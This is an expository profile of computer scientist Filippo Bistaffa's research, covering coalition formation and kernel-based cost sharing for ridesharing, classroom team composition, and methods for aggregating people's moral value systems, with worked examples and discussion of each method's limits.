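# Filippo Bistaffa: from coalition formation to value alignment in multi-agent systems

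## Career and collaborators, from Verona to Barcelona

Filippo Bistaffa is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), near Barcelona. He trained in Italy and has done nearly all of his work with collaborators. Most of his research concerns algorithms that put people or programs into groups, such as commuters who could share a car or households that could buy electricity together. Since 2022 he has also co-written papers on moral values, including how to combine the values of people who disagree.

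In this field, an agent is a person or program that makes its own decisions. A multi-agent system is a setting where several agents act and affect one another, such as a road full of drivers. Coalition formation means dividing agents into groups to maximise total benefit or minimise total cost. Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour, or a society's rules, fit human moral values.

Coalition formation starts with a set of agents and a function v that assigns every possible group S a number v(S), the amount its members could earn or save by acting together. The task is to split the agents into separate groups so that the sum of these numbers is as large as possible. Three agents can be split in five ways and ten agents in 115,975, so a computer cannot try every split for realistic numbers of agents. Researchers call v(S) the "value" of the group, meaning money or some other measurable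 gain, so this use of the word does not help date Bistaffa's interest in moral values.

### Pavia and Verona

Filippo Bistaffa earned a first degree in computer engineering from the University of Pavia in September 2009 and a master's in engineering and computer science from the University of Verona in March 2012, according to a curriculum vitae dated August 2019 (Bistaffa, 2019). Alessandro Farinelli supervised the master's thesis, and Meritxell Vinyals co-supervised it.

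Bistaffa's thesis, *Stable Coalition Formation in the Energy Market Using Graphical Model Based Approach* (2011), contains much of his later work in an early form. It starts from the difficulty of storing large amounts of electricity efficiently. Power stations have to produce electricity as people use it, which is mostly in the morning and the evening. The cheap stations that carry the steady load are slow to start and stop, so more expensive and more polluting plants cover the peaks, and these plants account for most of what consumers pay. If households with different habits buy as a single customer, their combined demand is flatter, and they can order more of their electricity well in advance on the forward market, where prices are lower.

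Bistaffa used a social network to limit which households could group together. People joined only groups in which they knew someone directly, partly because strangers might misreport their consumption or fail to pay, and partly because the restriction leaves far fewer groups for the computer to examine.

A group also has to stay together once it has formed. Households will leave if they can do better elsewhere, so in the thesis Bistaffa looked for payments in the core, a standard idea from game theory. A division of the gains is in the core if the members of every possible group S together receive at least v(S). Suppose that three households A, B and C can save €30 together, while A and B can save €24 without C. An equal split is not in the core, because A and B get only €20 between them and would leave. A split of €12, €12 and €6 is in the core, provided that neither A nor B could save more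 than €18 in a pair with C and no household could save more than its share alone. In some games, no division is in the core.

The algorithm, which builds on earlier work by Vinyals and colleagues, finds the groups and the payments at the same time. It arranges the households in a hierarchy, and those at the bottom send messages upwards with the payment they would require to join a given group. The algorithm then uses these demands to pick a set of groups that satisfies everyone, if one exists. If the network contains loops, one household at a time fixes its decision and drops out, and the procedure runs again on the smaller problem.

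Bistaffa tested this on real consumption profiles of households in the United Kingdom, placed on artificial social networks of several shapes and densities, and checked the answers against a commercial optimisation package. He also included the cost of coordinating larger groups, because if merging two groups were always beneficial, the solution would be to put everyone in one group. The simulated households saved money and their joint peaks shrank. Since both the friendships and the market conditions were simulated, these results are better evidence that the method works as designed than of what a real neighbourhood would save.

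Bistaffa stayed at Verona for his doctorate, again under Farinelli, with a €41,000 grant from the Cariverona Foundation that ran from January 2013 to December 2015. He received the degree in April 2016 for a thesis on graph-constrained coalition formation, in which a network of contacts limits who can be grouped with whom. Shared rides were one of its main applications.

Bistaffa made two research visits during his doctorate. In June 2013 he spent a month at IIIA-CSIC, the institute he would later join. From June 2014 to March 2015 he visited the University of Southampton, where he studied AI methods for sustainable urban commuting. His first post after his doctoral grant ended was back at Verona, as a research associate from January 2016 to June 2017. Farinelli led a €29,000 project on sustainable commuting there over the same eighteen months.

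### The fellowship and the move to Barcelona

In June 2017 Bistaffa moved to IIIA-CSIC on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers who change country, worth about €158,000 over two years. That November he came first in the computing category of Juan de la Cierva, a Spanish postdoctoral scheme, but turned the grant down.

The fellowship project was called "Collectiveware". According to its description in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, existing algorithms could not form groups on the scale, or with the quality, that real applications need. The plan was to exploit the structure of each problem, such as the social network in the energy thesis, and to run the algorithms on highly parallel hardware, which performs many calculations at once. Bistaffa had experience of both, having worked at Verona with Farinelli and Nicola Bombieri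 on using graphics processors, chips made for drawing images, to speed up optimisation.

The project's applications seem to have changed. The CORDIS description lists planned tests on collective energy purchasing and team formation. A CSIC project page instead lists shared mobility and cooperative learning, and adds the aim of helping policy makers make better collective decisions. Bistaffa's publication list fits the CSIC page better. For 2018 and 2019, it includes three publications on composing teams and one on a simulator for large-scale ridesharing, but none on buying energy.

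He stayed at the institute after the fellowship. In July 2023 Barcelona Metròpolis, the city's magazine, described him as a senior scientist there.

### Co-authors on groups, payments and teams

Farinelli is Bistaffa's longest-standing collaborator and co-wrote every joint paper from 2012 to 2017 listed in the 2019 CV. Vinyals and Alex Rogers also co-wrote the first ones, on energy consumers. Sarvapali Ramchurn joined in 2014 for a paper on forming coalitions over networks, then worked with Bistaffa and Farinelli on ridesharing. Georgios Chalkiadakis joined when the ridesharing work turned to payments. He co-wrote the 2015 paper on recommending fair payments for shared rides and the long 2017 journal article that treats ridesharing as a cooperative game.

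Bistaffa's collaboration with researchers in Barcelona began before the fellowship. Jesús Cerquides and Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar, both of IIIA-CSIC, appear as co-authors from May 2014, less than a year after his month at the institute, so the visit may well have led to the papers. The three worked with Farinelli and Ramchurn on coalition formation restricted by a network. Rodríguez-Aguilar later became the principal investigator of the fellowship project, and he is the one person who connects nearly all of Bistaffa's work in Barcelona. Christian Blum, also at the institute, worked with Bistaffa on the ridesharing simulator and, with Ewa Andrejczuk and Carles Sierra, on how to compose teams whose members differ from one another.

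### The turn to moral values

None of the titles in the 2019 CV concerns morals. The first later title that might suggest them is *Shared value economics* (2020), which Bistaffa co-wrote, but its "value" is economic. "Shared value" is a term from business theory for the idea that a company can make money in ways that also benefit society. Critics had found it vague, and the paper responds with axioms, or explicit formal conditions. It then defines shared value economics as coalition formation among agents who take the best decisions with long-term sustainability in view. It uses utility functions, which turn outcomes into numbers, to measure the results, and the core to define when value counts as shared. Both tools come from the energy thesis. Although the paper has a social purpose, it belongs with the work on coalitions.

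According to his entry on the bibliography site CSAuthors, Bistaffa's work on value alignment began in earnest in 2022, when he and his colleagues presented a paper on value system aggregation, which means computing one value system to represent a group whose members hold different ones. Roger Lera-Leri was the first author, and Bistaffa's other co-authors were Marc Serramia, Maite López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar.

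Three of those co-authors, Serramia, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, were already publishing by 2020 on how to choose norms (rules that permit, require or forbid an action) according to the moral values they promote. So Bistaffa appears to have joined their existing line of research and brought a background in optimisation to it. In 2023 he co-authored an article on computing norms that fit a society's values with all three and Manel Rodríguez-Soto, who specialises in training agents by trial and error to respect moral values while they carry out a task.

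How large a share of his work is this? The titles in *Filippo Bistaffa* give a rough answer:

| Year | Entries | On moral values |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 |
| 2024 | 7 | 1 |
| 2025 (to August) | 5 | 0 |

Besides the article on norms, the 2023 group includes two papers on inferring which values people hold and one that uses inductive logic programming, which learns readable logical rules from examples, to make alignment with several moral values transparent. The 2024 entry is again about aggregation, this time to support decisions. These six entries out of 21 are a substantial part of his output, but they are concentrated in 2023. Because publication lags behind research, the 2023 peak probably reflects work done a year or so earlier.

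The profile in Barcelona Metròpolis also supports this. Published in the middle of his busiest year of work on moral values, it described his research as optimisation through cooperation, with shared mobility, collective energy purchasing and cooperative learning as examples, and did not mention morals. It is limited evidence, though, because it is a short note accompanying an article on shared mobility.

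### Optimisation since 2020

Transport has remained the most regular theme. Papers from 2020 and 2021 cover predicting requests for shared rides and measuring what ridesharing offers travellers and policy makers. Two more, from 2021 and 2022, are about planning routes for vehicles whose operators negotiate automatically. A 2024 article is about predicting air pollution across urban areas, and a 2025 conference paper presents a way to recommend walking routes in Barcelona that reduce a pedestrian's exposure to it. The route planner looks like a natural use for the predictions, since it needs to know how polluted the air is from place to place.

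Bistaffa also continued to work on coalition formation. In 2022 he and his co-authors published a faster method that replaces a hard grouping problem with a simpler, approximately equivalent one. A 2024 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* presents a way to form groups with an attention model, a type of neural network related to those behind today's chatbots. Another paper from that year uses attention to assign pickup and delivery jobs to agents.

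Of these papers, a 2024 study of hotel pricing comes closest to ethics. It proposes a policy for dynamic pricing (changing prices as conditions change) that is meant to be fair to more than one side of the market. Bistaffa had worked on fairness between parties with conflicting interests since the ridesharing payments of 2015, so this study brings his older work close to his interest in values, though only fairness appears in the title.

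Two newer topics concern the optimisation tools themselves. One is explaining the results of mixed-integer linear programming, a standard way to state planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of buses to run. The software returns a best plan without explaining it, and a July 2025 paper presents graphical explanations of such results. The other is combining large language models with metaheuristics, which are general search methods that find good solutions to hard problems but don't guarantee the best ones. That work came out as a preprint in 2024 and in *IEEE Access* in 2025, so it accounts for two of the 21 entries in the table. A related 2025 paper is about generating tests of how well models that handle both images and text can analyse graphs.

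Education is a smaller part of Bistaffa's work, beginning with a 2022 paper on software agents that assist lifelong learning. One of the latest entries in *Filippo Bistaffa* is an August 2025 journal article on how to compute degree plans that give students the skills a particular job requires.

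## Forming groups and dividing the gains: shared rides

Organising shared rides means deciding who should travel with whom and how the people in each car should divide the cost. *Algorithms for Graph-Constrained Coalition Formation in the Real World* (Bistaffa, Farinelli and colleagues, 2016) presents CFSS, a search algorithm for forming the groups. *A cooperative game-theoretic approach to the social ridesharing problem* (Bistaffa, Farinelli and colleagues, 2017) adapts CFSS to cars and adds a second algorithm, PK, for the payments.

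### Why grouping is hard

Ten people can be split into groups in 115,975 ways, and twenty people in about 52 trillion. Each car also needs a route, and a driver with four passengers can choose from 2,520 valid orders of pick-ups and drop-offs. Earlier exact methods stored the value of every possible group in memory, so they could handle only about 30 agents.

Graph-constrained coalition formation allows a group only if the friendship network connects its members without going through anyone outside the group. If ten people form a chain in which each knows only the next, just 512 of the 115,975 ways to split them into groups remain. If everyone knows everyone, the network rules out nothing. The restricted problem is still NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. CFSS (Coalition Formation for Sparse Synergies) relies on most people knowing only a few of the others.

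### How CFSS searches

In an invented example, three commuters would each pay €10 to travel alone. A knows B, and B knows C, but A and C are strangers. A shared trip costs a total of €13 for A and B, €14 for B and C, and €25 for all three.

CFSS starts with everyone alone, at a total of €30, and colours both friendship links green, meaning that it may still merge the people at either end. It first merges A and B, leaving C alone, for a total of €23. Merging along the remaining green link, between AB and C, puts all three in one car at €25.

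The algorithm then returns to the start and colours the link between A and B red, which keeps those two apart from then on. It merges B and C, which gives A plus BC at €24. The link between A and BC includes the red link, so it turns red too, and the search ends. The best permitted plan is AB plus C at €23. A and C could share a car for €11, for a total of €21, but they have no link, so CFSS never evaluates that plan.

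The colours ensure that each grouping comes up exactly once. If the three were all friends, there would be eight ways to choose which links to merge but only five different groupings, because merging any two links puts everyone together. The search also needs little memory, since it follows one branch at a time and keeps only the steps that led to its current position.

CFSS saves most of its time by skipping branches. Before exploring a branch, it computes an optimistic estimate of the best result that any grouping in that branch could reach. If the estimate is no better than the best plan so far, CFSS skips the whole branch. In the example, if a quick estimate showed that no trip with all three could cost less than €24, CFSS would not need to plan that trip.

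The estimate has to be quick to compute and must never be too pessimistic. When households buy energy together, merging groups makes the energy cheaper but the group harder to manage. CFSS therefore calculates the energy cost as if all households still connected by green links had merged, and the management cost as if no further households had merged. No real plan can cost less than these two combined. In tests with 30 households, this estimate let CFSS find the best plan after examining an average of 0.32% of the possible groupings.

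Car journeys don't divide up so neatly, because a passenger on the driver's route lowers the total cost while one across town may raise it, so the ridesharing version needs other estimates. The simplest applies when each car has exactly one driver. Adding passengers then never makes a car's journey cheaper, so the cost of the cars already formed is a lower bound on the cost of any grouping further along that branch.

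CFSS can also use the same estimates to stop early and guarantee how close its solution is to the optimum. Suppose that when time runs out, the best plan found so far costs €110, and the estimates show that no plan could cost less than €100. That plan is then at most 10% more expensive than the optimum, even though the optimum is unknown. With 2,732 households and a limit of 100 seconds, CFSS found energy plans that cost at most 1.12 times the optimum.

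Bistaffa and colleagues report weaknesses in the method. On a fairly sparse network of 30 households, it was 4.7 times faster than DyCE, the best earlier algorithm, but on a denser one DyCE was 44 times faster. C-Link, a heuristic that makes one merger after another without undoing any, also found energy plans that were 3% to 9% better in the same time, though it doesn't guarantee their quality.

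### Dividing the saving

In the example, A and B save €7 by sharing, since they pay €13 instead of €20. An equal split would give each of them €3.50. But B could travel with C instead, and that pair would save €6, while A has nobody else to travel with.

The kernel, which Davis and Maschler introduced in 1965, bases payments on these threats. Here v(S) is what a group S could save, and x(S) is what its members save in total under the current split. The surplus of A over B is the largest value of v(S) − x(S) among permitted groups that include A but not B. It measures the most A could gain, or the least A would lose, by leaving B. A split is in the kernel when any two people in the same car have equal surpluses over each other.

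Without B, A can only travel alone and save nothing, so A's surplus is 0 − x(A). Without A, B can join C, who currently saves nothing, so B's surplus is 6 − x(B). These surpluses are equal when B gets €6 more than A. They have €7 to divide, so B gets €6.50 and A gets €0.50. Of the €13 fare, A pays €9.50 and B pays €3.50.

PK reaches this answer in one step. It starts with the equal split, where A's surplus is −3.5 and B's is 2.5, and moves half the difference, €3, from A to B. With more people, it repeats such transfers until the largest remaining difference is very small, and it never makes anyone pay more than they would alone.

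Bistaffa and colleagues write that people perceive kernel payments as fair because nobody feels compelled to claim part of a partner's share. Fairness in this sense means balanced bargaining power, and the resulting shares can be far from equal. Suppose A and C become friends. The best plan is now AC plus B at €21, and the kernel gives A a saving of €5, C €4 and B nothing. A's saving is ten times what it was and B has lost theirs, although all three make the same journeys as before.

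The new friendship also shows why the ridesharing paper doesn't use the core, the stricter standard in Bistaffa's master's thesis. The three possible pairs could save €7, €6 and €9. To keep every pair from breaking away, the three commuters would need at least €11 between them, half the sum of those figures, but the best plan saves only €9, so no division is in the core. In the paper's tests, the core was empty in 75% of cases with 13 or more commuters, whereas a kernel division always exists. The Shapley value, which pays people according to their average contribution, is another common standard of fairness, but it takes too long to compute for large groups.

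### Trips from Beijing, friendships from Twitter

No public dataset covered both people's journeys and their friendships, so Bistaffa and colleagues combined two unrelated ones. They took trips from GeoLife, a Microsoft Research collection of GPS tracks, and placed them on a map of Beijing. The friendships came from Twitter. Cars had five seats, driving cost €0.06 per kilometre, and commuters without a car paid €3 for public transport.

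Sharing cut the total cost by 36.22% when half of the commuters had cars, and by 23.49% when a tenth did. A simple rule that sent each driver to the nearest next stop saved at most 19.55%.

These figures don't account for when people want to travel. Once commuters had preferred times, the saving fell to between 3.62% and 8.79%, depending on how many people wanted to leave around the same time. The highest saving was 14.24%, when drivers accepted much wider time windows than everyone else. Part of the drop comes from counting inconvenience as a cost, at €2 for each hour a trip differed from someone's preferred times.

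The 36.22% saving is also weak evidence that sharing rides reduces traffic. In all of these tests, every driver took their own car, so sharing removed no cars from the road. The saving came from tickets that passengers no longer bought, minus the fuel for detours.

The results are stronger as tests of the algorithms. CFSS found the best plan for 100 commuters in about two hours at most. When commuters had preferred times, which rule out many groups, it took 30 seconds. For 2,000 commuters, it produced plans within 100 seconds that cost at most 1.41 times the optimum, while C-Link's plans cost more than twice as much as those from CFSS. PK, running on several processor cores, then computed kernel payments for 2,000 people in 13 to 50 minutes. On smaller problems it was up to 84 times faster than the previous method, largely because it evaluates each permitted group only once.

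The payments followed the pattern of the invented example. The researchers scored each person's payment on a scale from the lowest in their car to the highest. The least-connected people scored 171% higher than the best-connected, and drivers scored 16% lower than passengers. People with flexible schedules also paid less. A newcomer to a city could therefore pay more than a well-connected neighbour for the same ride, and the researchers did not ask commuters whether they would find that fair.

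The data also can't show whether real people would accept the rides. The simulated commuters take part whenever the plan includes them, and they never cancel. A Twitter connection is a poor sign that two people would share a car, and the network rule allows strangers to travel together if a mutual friend is in the car. On the other hand, real friends often live or work near each other. Pairing the two datasets at random ignores this, which may have made some rides look harder to share than they are.

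Work on graphics processors in the same period produced CUBE. Bistaffa and Farinelli report in *Sviluppo di modelli e tecniche di Intelligenza Artificiale per la mobilità sostenibile* that CUBE runs a general optimisation method up to 696 times faster than the version for ordinary processors. CUBE came out of the Verona project on sustainable commuting, but CFSS remained the main technique for shared rides.

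### Measuring the benefits for a city

In Barcelona, Bistaffa turned from the savings of groups of friends to the benefits of ridesharing for a whole city. In *A Computational Approach to Quantify the Benefits of Ridesharing*, he, Blum and colleagues dropped the friendship network and let any travellers share a car if their requests overlapped in time, there were enough seats and at least one of them could drive. They used 343,363 taxi requests from Manhattan on Saturday 3 December 2016 as a stand-in for the trips that people with private cars might share.

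Requests arrive at about 400 a minute, and the system has one minute to process each batch. It spends about 20 seconds grouping passengers into promising cars and 40 seconds choosing the best combination of cars that puts nobody in two. It then sends off only the cars with a passenger who can't wait any longer, and returns everyone else to the pool in case a better match appears. In small tests, this achieved 88.3% of what would have been possible if all future requests had been known.

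Policy makers can set the weights the system gives to the environment and to travellers' time, and see how the results depend on adoption, the share of travellers who use the service. The table compares results at the lowest and highest environmental weights the researchers tested. At the highest, the system ignores delays, meaning extra time in the car. Emissions fall in proportion to the reduction in distance driven.

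| Adoption | CO2 cut, lowest weight | Delay | CO2 cut, highest weight | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.85% | 10 s | 11.79% | 73 s |
| 40% | 19.29% | 17 s | 25.96% | 121 s |
| 80% | 44.68% | 26 s | 55.67% | 190 s |
| 100% | 57.75% | 30 s | 70.78% | 221 s |

Adoption matters far more than the weights. If everyone takes part, even the setting that gives most weight to travellers' time cuts emissions by more than half, with a delay of 30 seconds in the car. The number of trips falls by at least 15.08% and at most 80.08%. Including the wait for a match and a pick-up, the greenest setting delays each traveller by just under ten minutes.

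But the study sets adoption as an input to the simulation rather than predicting how many people would join. Bistaffa and colleagues cite census figures in which about 9.3% of American commuters carpooled and 76.4% drove alone, so even the 20% row would require carpooling to double. They also had to assume how long people would wait for a match, usually five minutes, because taxi records don't include it. The results are best read as estimates of what a city could gain if it persuaded people to share.

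### Teams in the classroom

EduTeams, a free web tool from IIIA-CSIC, applies grouping algorithms to school and university classes. According to AIhub's *Team formation techniques in education* (2021), it divides a class into teams of the same size. The research behind the tool, *Synergistic Team Composition* by Andrejczuk, Bistaffa and colleagues (2019), defines a good team as one that is diverse in personality and gender and has all the skills for its task. Students' answers to 20 short questions place them on four personality scales adapted from the Myers-Briggs test.

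Commuters who share a ride can pay each other to even out a lopsided arrangement, but students in a weak classroom team have no such remedy, so the grouping itself has to be fair. The researchers therefore look for teams of roughly equal strength across the class. Bistaffa returns to this concern in his later work on egalitarian and utilitarian ways to combine values. The researchers offer an exact algorithm for small problems and a faster one, SynTeam, for larger ones. In the worst cases, SynTeam's solutions had between 75% and 95% of the best possible value. When time was limited and teams had more than three members, SynTeam did better than the exact algorithm.

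It is harder to establish whether such teams learn more. Andrejczuk and colleagues review conflicting studies on personality and team performance. Vendrell and Sierra (2025), in *EDUTEAMS*, reported better cohesion, participation and performance in vocational and higher education, as well as less organising work for teachers. But this was a descriptive first validation, so it can't show that the algorithm caused the improvement. They recommend the tool from age 16, because students have to register individually. A sister product, Edu2com, adapts the technology to recruitment and human resources, according to CSIC's *Computational approach foster diverse teams*.

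### The case to the public

Bistaffa's clearest statement for general readers is probably *Artificial intelligence fostering shared and sustainable mobility* (2023), an article in Barcelona Metròpolis. The magazine's author pages list Pedro Meseguer, who works on constraint reasoning and search, and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar as his co-authors, so the article's opinions belong to all three.

They call public transport the best solution for cities but only a partial one, because new neighbourhoods can wait years for good connections, and they propose shared cars to fill the gap. They present a simulator based on the Manhattan study, which authorities can use to see the effects of a chosen policy or to find the policy that would meet set targets for emissions and delays. The article also describes "green routes" for pedestrians and cyclists in Barcelona, which in simulations cut exposure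 to pollution and noise by 20% to 40% while making trips 10% to 20% longer.

The article opens with its most favourable results, an 80% cut in traffic and a 70% cut in emissions, and mentions only later that they depend on full adoption. It does include the caveat that sharing will relieve congestion "if citizens cooperate". It closes by placing the work within "AI for good", which it describes as including more liveable cities, less social inequality and better access to health and knowledge, aims that "give deeper meaning to our technical efforts".

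## Combining different people's moral values

Policy makers who use the ridesharing simulator have to decide how much emissions should count against travellers' time. Residents are likely to disagree about that, partly because they hold different values. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) address the general question of which values an AI system should follow when people disagree. Most earlier research on value alignment had assumed a single value system, either one person's or a whole society's. The 2022 paper starts from the philosopher Iason Gabriel's point that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about values, and sets out a way to compute a compromise.

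### Putting a value system into numbers

Two people can care about respect and still disagree about what it requires. At a funeral, one may show respect by wearing black and the other by wearing white. A value system therefore has to record how a person interprets each value, as well as how much they care about it.

The interpretation consists of two judgement functions for each value. For each action, one gives a score from −1 to 1 for doing it, and the other gives a score for not doing it. A positive score means the value is promoted, and a negative score means it is harmed. The two scores don't have to be equal and opposite. Someone might score giving to charity at 0.8 for generosity but not giving at only −0.1, because they admire donors without blaming people who don't give.

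The rest of the value system consists of preferences between values, each scored from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 for environmental protection over economic development means a clear preference for the environment, and 0.5 means indifference.

### One formula for many compromises

The compromise is the set of scores with the smallest distance from everyone's own scores:

U = ( Σ wᵢ |Jᵢ − J|ᵖ )^(1/p)

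Here Jᵢ is a score from person i, J is the compromise on the same score, and wᵢ is person i's weight, or social influence. The sum covers every person and every score. Lera-Leri and colleagues apply the formula first to the judgements and then, separately, to the preferences between values.

They call p the ethical principle, because it determines whose disagreement matters most. Suppose three people with equal weights score the same action at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. At p = 1, the formula adds up the disagreements as they are, and the best compromise is the median, 0.3. Total disagreement is then 0.7, but the third person is 0.6 away from the compromise. At p = 2, large disagreements count for more, and the compromise is the mean, about 0.47. At p = infinity, only the largest disagreement counts, so the compromise is 0.55, midway between the lowest and highest scores. Nobody is more than 0.35 away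 from it, but total disagreement rises to 0.95.

The formula comes from Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, who could solve it only for p = 1 and p = infinity. Lera-Leri and colleagues proved that it is a case of ℓp-regression, a standard problem of finding the unknowns that best fit a set of data. Here the data are everyone's scores, and the unknowns are the compromise scores. Linear programming solves the problem for p = 1 and p = infinity, and a weighted average solves it for p = 2. For any other p, the researchers use an algorithm that solves a series of p = 2 problems, adjusting the weights each time, and is guaranteed to reach the answer. When p is finite, each compromise score can also be calculated separately, as in the example, so a simpler method would probably work as well.

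The researchers call the p = 1 end utilitarian and the other end egalitarian, following González-Pachón and Romero. Both names fit only loosely. Utilitarians usually add up people's well-being, while this formula adds up distances between opinions. The researchers also link the egalitarian end to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off, but the worst-off person here is whoever has the most unusual opinions, who could be rich and powerful.

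### Religion, divorce and adoption in 34 countries

To demonstrate the method, Lera-Leri and colleagues used the European Values Study, a large survey, to build a value system for each of 34 countries. They chose two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its citizens who call religion important, which ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The judgements for religiosity come from religious citizens' opinions of the two actions, and those for permissiveness come from other citizens' opinions.

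The table shows the compromise when countries are weighted by population. Its figures come from *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024), a longer follow-up by Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues.

| p | Preference for religiosity | Adoption (religiosity) | Divorce (religiosity) | Adoption (permissiveness) | Divorce (permissiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.123 | 0.187 | 0.503 |
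| 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.111 | 0.059 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.364 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | −0.148 | 0.027 | −0.077 | 0.159 |

At p = 1, Europe prefers permissiveness and mildly accepts both actions. Between p = 2 and p = 3 the preference switches to religiosity, and by p = infinity, adoption scores negatively under both values.

The final preference of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia's and Czechia's figures. Germany's figure is 0.36, but any value between 0.22 and 0.94 would give the same result. Population weights have no effect at this end of the scale, so the preference is also 0.580 when all countries count equally.

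A less obvious problem with the egalitarian end is that it determines only the most disputed score, adoption under permissiveness, where Azerbaijan (−0.85) and Iceland (0.70) are furthest apart. The best compromise leaves each of them nearly 0.78 away. Every other score can take any value that is no further than that from any country's score. For divorce under religiosity, anything from about −0.21 to 0.27 is equally good, so the formula doesn't determine whether divorce harms or promotes religiosity. This probably explains why the two papers give different scores for divorce under permissiveness at p = infinity, 0.234 in 2022 and 0.159 in 2024, both of which are valid solutions. The 2024 figures are close to the midpoint for each score, which is a sensible way to break the tie.

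A similar tie occurs at p = 1 when all countries count equally. Seventeen countries lean towards religiosity and seventeen towards permissiveness, so any preference between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 gives the same total disagreement. The 2022 paper reports 0.504 and describes religiosity as slightly preferred, but 0.49, which slightly favours permissiveness, would give the same total.

The researchers warn that the case is meant only to illustrate their method, not to give realistic insights into European values. The survey data also limit what the case can show, because nobody compared religiosity with permissiveness and there were no questions about not doing an action. The researchers assumed that the scores for not doing an action were the exact opposite of the scores for doing it.

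### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

The 2024 paper adds a case closer to a real decision. In 2020 the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about energy policy through a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online consultation in which people weigh policy options. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and explained their choices in writing. Researchers from Delft University of Technology worked with the Barcelona group on the paper. Its contribution statement lists Bistaffa under concept, methodology and software.

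The consultation's designers read the explanations and identified the five values that came up most often: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. A method by Luciano Siebert and colleagues then estimates each person's value system. It starts with a table of which values are relevant to which options, the same for everyone, and corrects it for each person:

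- If someone supports one option for the sake of nature and another for the sake of cooperation, although the table links both values to both options, the method keeps only the value that the person mentioned for each.
- If someone justifies an option with a value that the table doesn't link to it, the method adds the link and removes a value that the person didn't mention.
- Each value then scores the total points that the person gave to the options linked to it. These totals produce a ranking, and if two values tie, one that the person mentioned goes ahead of one they didn't.

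This gave 795 value systems to combine. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place, and the other three values tied behind them. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. At p = infinity, all five values tied in the middle of the ranking. Moving from p = 1 to p = infinity cut the largest disagreement from 3 places to 2 and raised the average disagreement by only 8%, but the resulting ranking places no value above another.

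The results were worse for the links between values and options. Every link was either 0 or 1 for each person, and no link had majority support, so the p = 1 compromise was 0 throughout, as if no value had any bearing on any option. At p = infinity, every link was 0.5. Neither result would have helped the municipality choose a policy. Only the average was informative. It showed, for example, that 45.2% of participants connected leadership with the option in which the municipality takes charge, and 39.6% connected self-determination with the one in which residents generate their own energy.

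### Who chooses p?

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of p to the decision-maker but offer a procedure. The decision-maker first computes the compromise for many values of p and measures how far each compromise is from those at the two ends of the range. The value of p at which the two distances are equal separates a utilitarian zone from an egalitarian one. This value was near 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one, so the same p can fall in different zones for different datasets, and even for judgements and preferences within one dataset. In the population-weighted European case of 2022, p = 2.5 was egalitarian for judgements but slightly utilitarian for preferences. The researchers therefore advise choosing a p that falls in the same zone for both, then checking how much average disagreement rises as the maximum falls.

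This guidance is useful for predicting what a given p will do, but not for establishing which p is right. Someone could also use it to reach a conclusion they had already chosen. In the European case, a decision-maker who wanted permissiveness to come first could pick p = 2, and one who wanted religiosity to come first could pick p = 3. Committing in advance to a zone, or to a limit on the largest disagreement, would make this harder. For future work, Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest letting each person choose their own p, which would need a new method for combining those choices.

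### From behaviour to a shared value system

Aggregation requires a value system for each person, but people rarely have one ready to provide. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023), Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, including Bistaffa, propose a three-step process called value inference. The steps are to identify the values that matter in a particular context, estimate how each person interprets and ranks them, and aggregate the results. They prefer evidence from people's choices and the reasons people give for them, because answers to direct questions about values are often hypothetical and a poor guide to behaviour.

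They don't think that software can do this alone, since people are often unaware of their own values until they face a concrete decision. In their example, policy makers are drafting COVID-19 rules, and the value system estimated for a citizen called Amber is far from the society's. A software agent working for Amber looks for the reason. The list of values may omit something she cares about, the estimate may be based on a wrong interpretation of her behaviour, or the aggregation may be at fault. The agent asks her why she supported a particular proposal, and her answer may lead to changes at any of the three steps. It may also turn out that her values really do differ from the society's. The paper is a research agenda and reports no tests of the full process.

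Liscio and colleagues also acknowledge two weaknesses in the 2022 method. The first is that a single false answer can change the egalitarian result. Because this setting protects people with unusual opinions, people can gain by exaggerating theirs. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, if the first person claims −1 instead of 0.2, the compromise at p = infinity drops from 0.55 to −0.05, while at p = 1 it stays at 0.3.

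The other weakness is that a single compromise may represent nobody when people fall into distinct groups. Liscio and colleagues suggest computing several compromises, and they point out that sorting people into groups is a coalition formation problem.

### When one compromise isn't enough

In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) call the 2022 paper's method the only one so far for aggregating value systems. They criticise the paper, which Marc Serramia co-authored, for leaving the method's formal properties largely unstudied. They also give guidelines on which kind of method suits which situation.

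Abia and colleagues first consider how people interpret values. Suppose two people both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. A compromise will still put security first, but its judgement of guns will fall somewhere in the middle and suit neither of them. The researchers recommend combining personal interpretations only when they are fairly similar. Otherwise, they recommend having everyone rank values with agreed meanings, and say it may help to split a disputed value into two, such as public and private security.

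Abia and colleagues' main example for choosing p is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Turnout is usually low (about 6.5% of the population in Paris in 2023), so a value system for the whole city could correct for the missing votes. They recommend p = 1 when opinions are similar or when a small group wants to sabotage the process, p = infinity when a minority needs protection, such as people who need ramps instead of stairs, and something in between when turnout is uneven. The formula treats both the saboteurs and the people who need ramps as outliers, so somebody has to decide which of them deserves more influence before choosing p.

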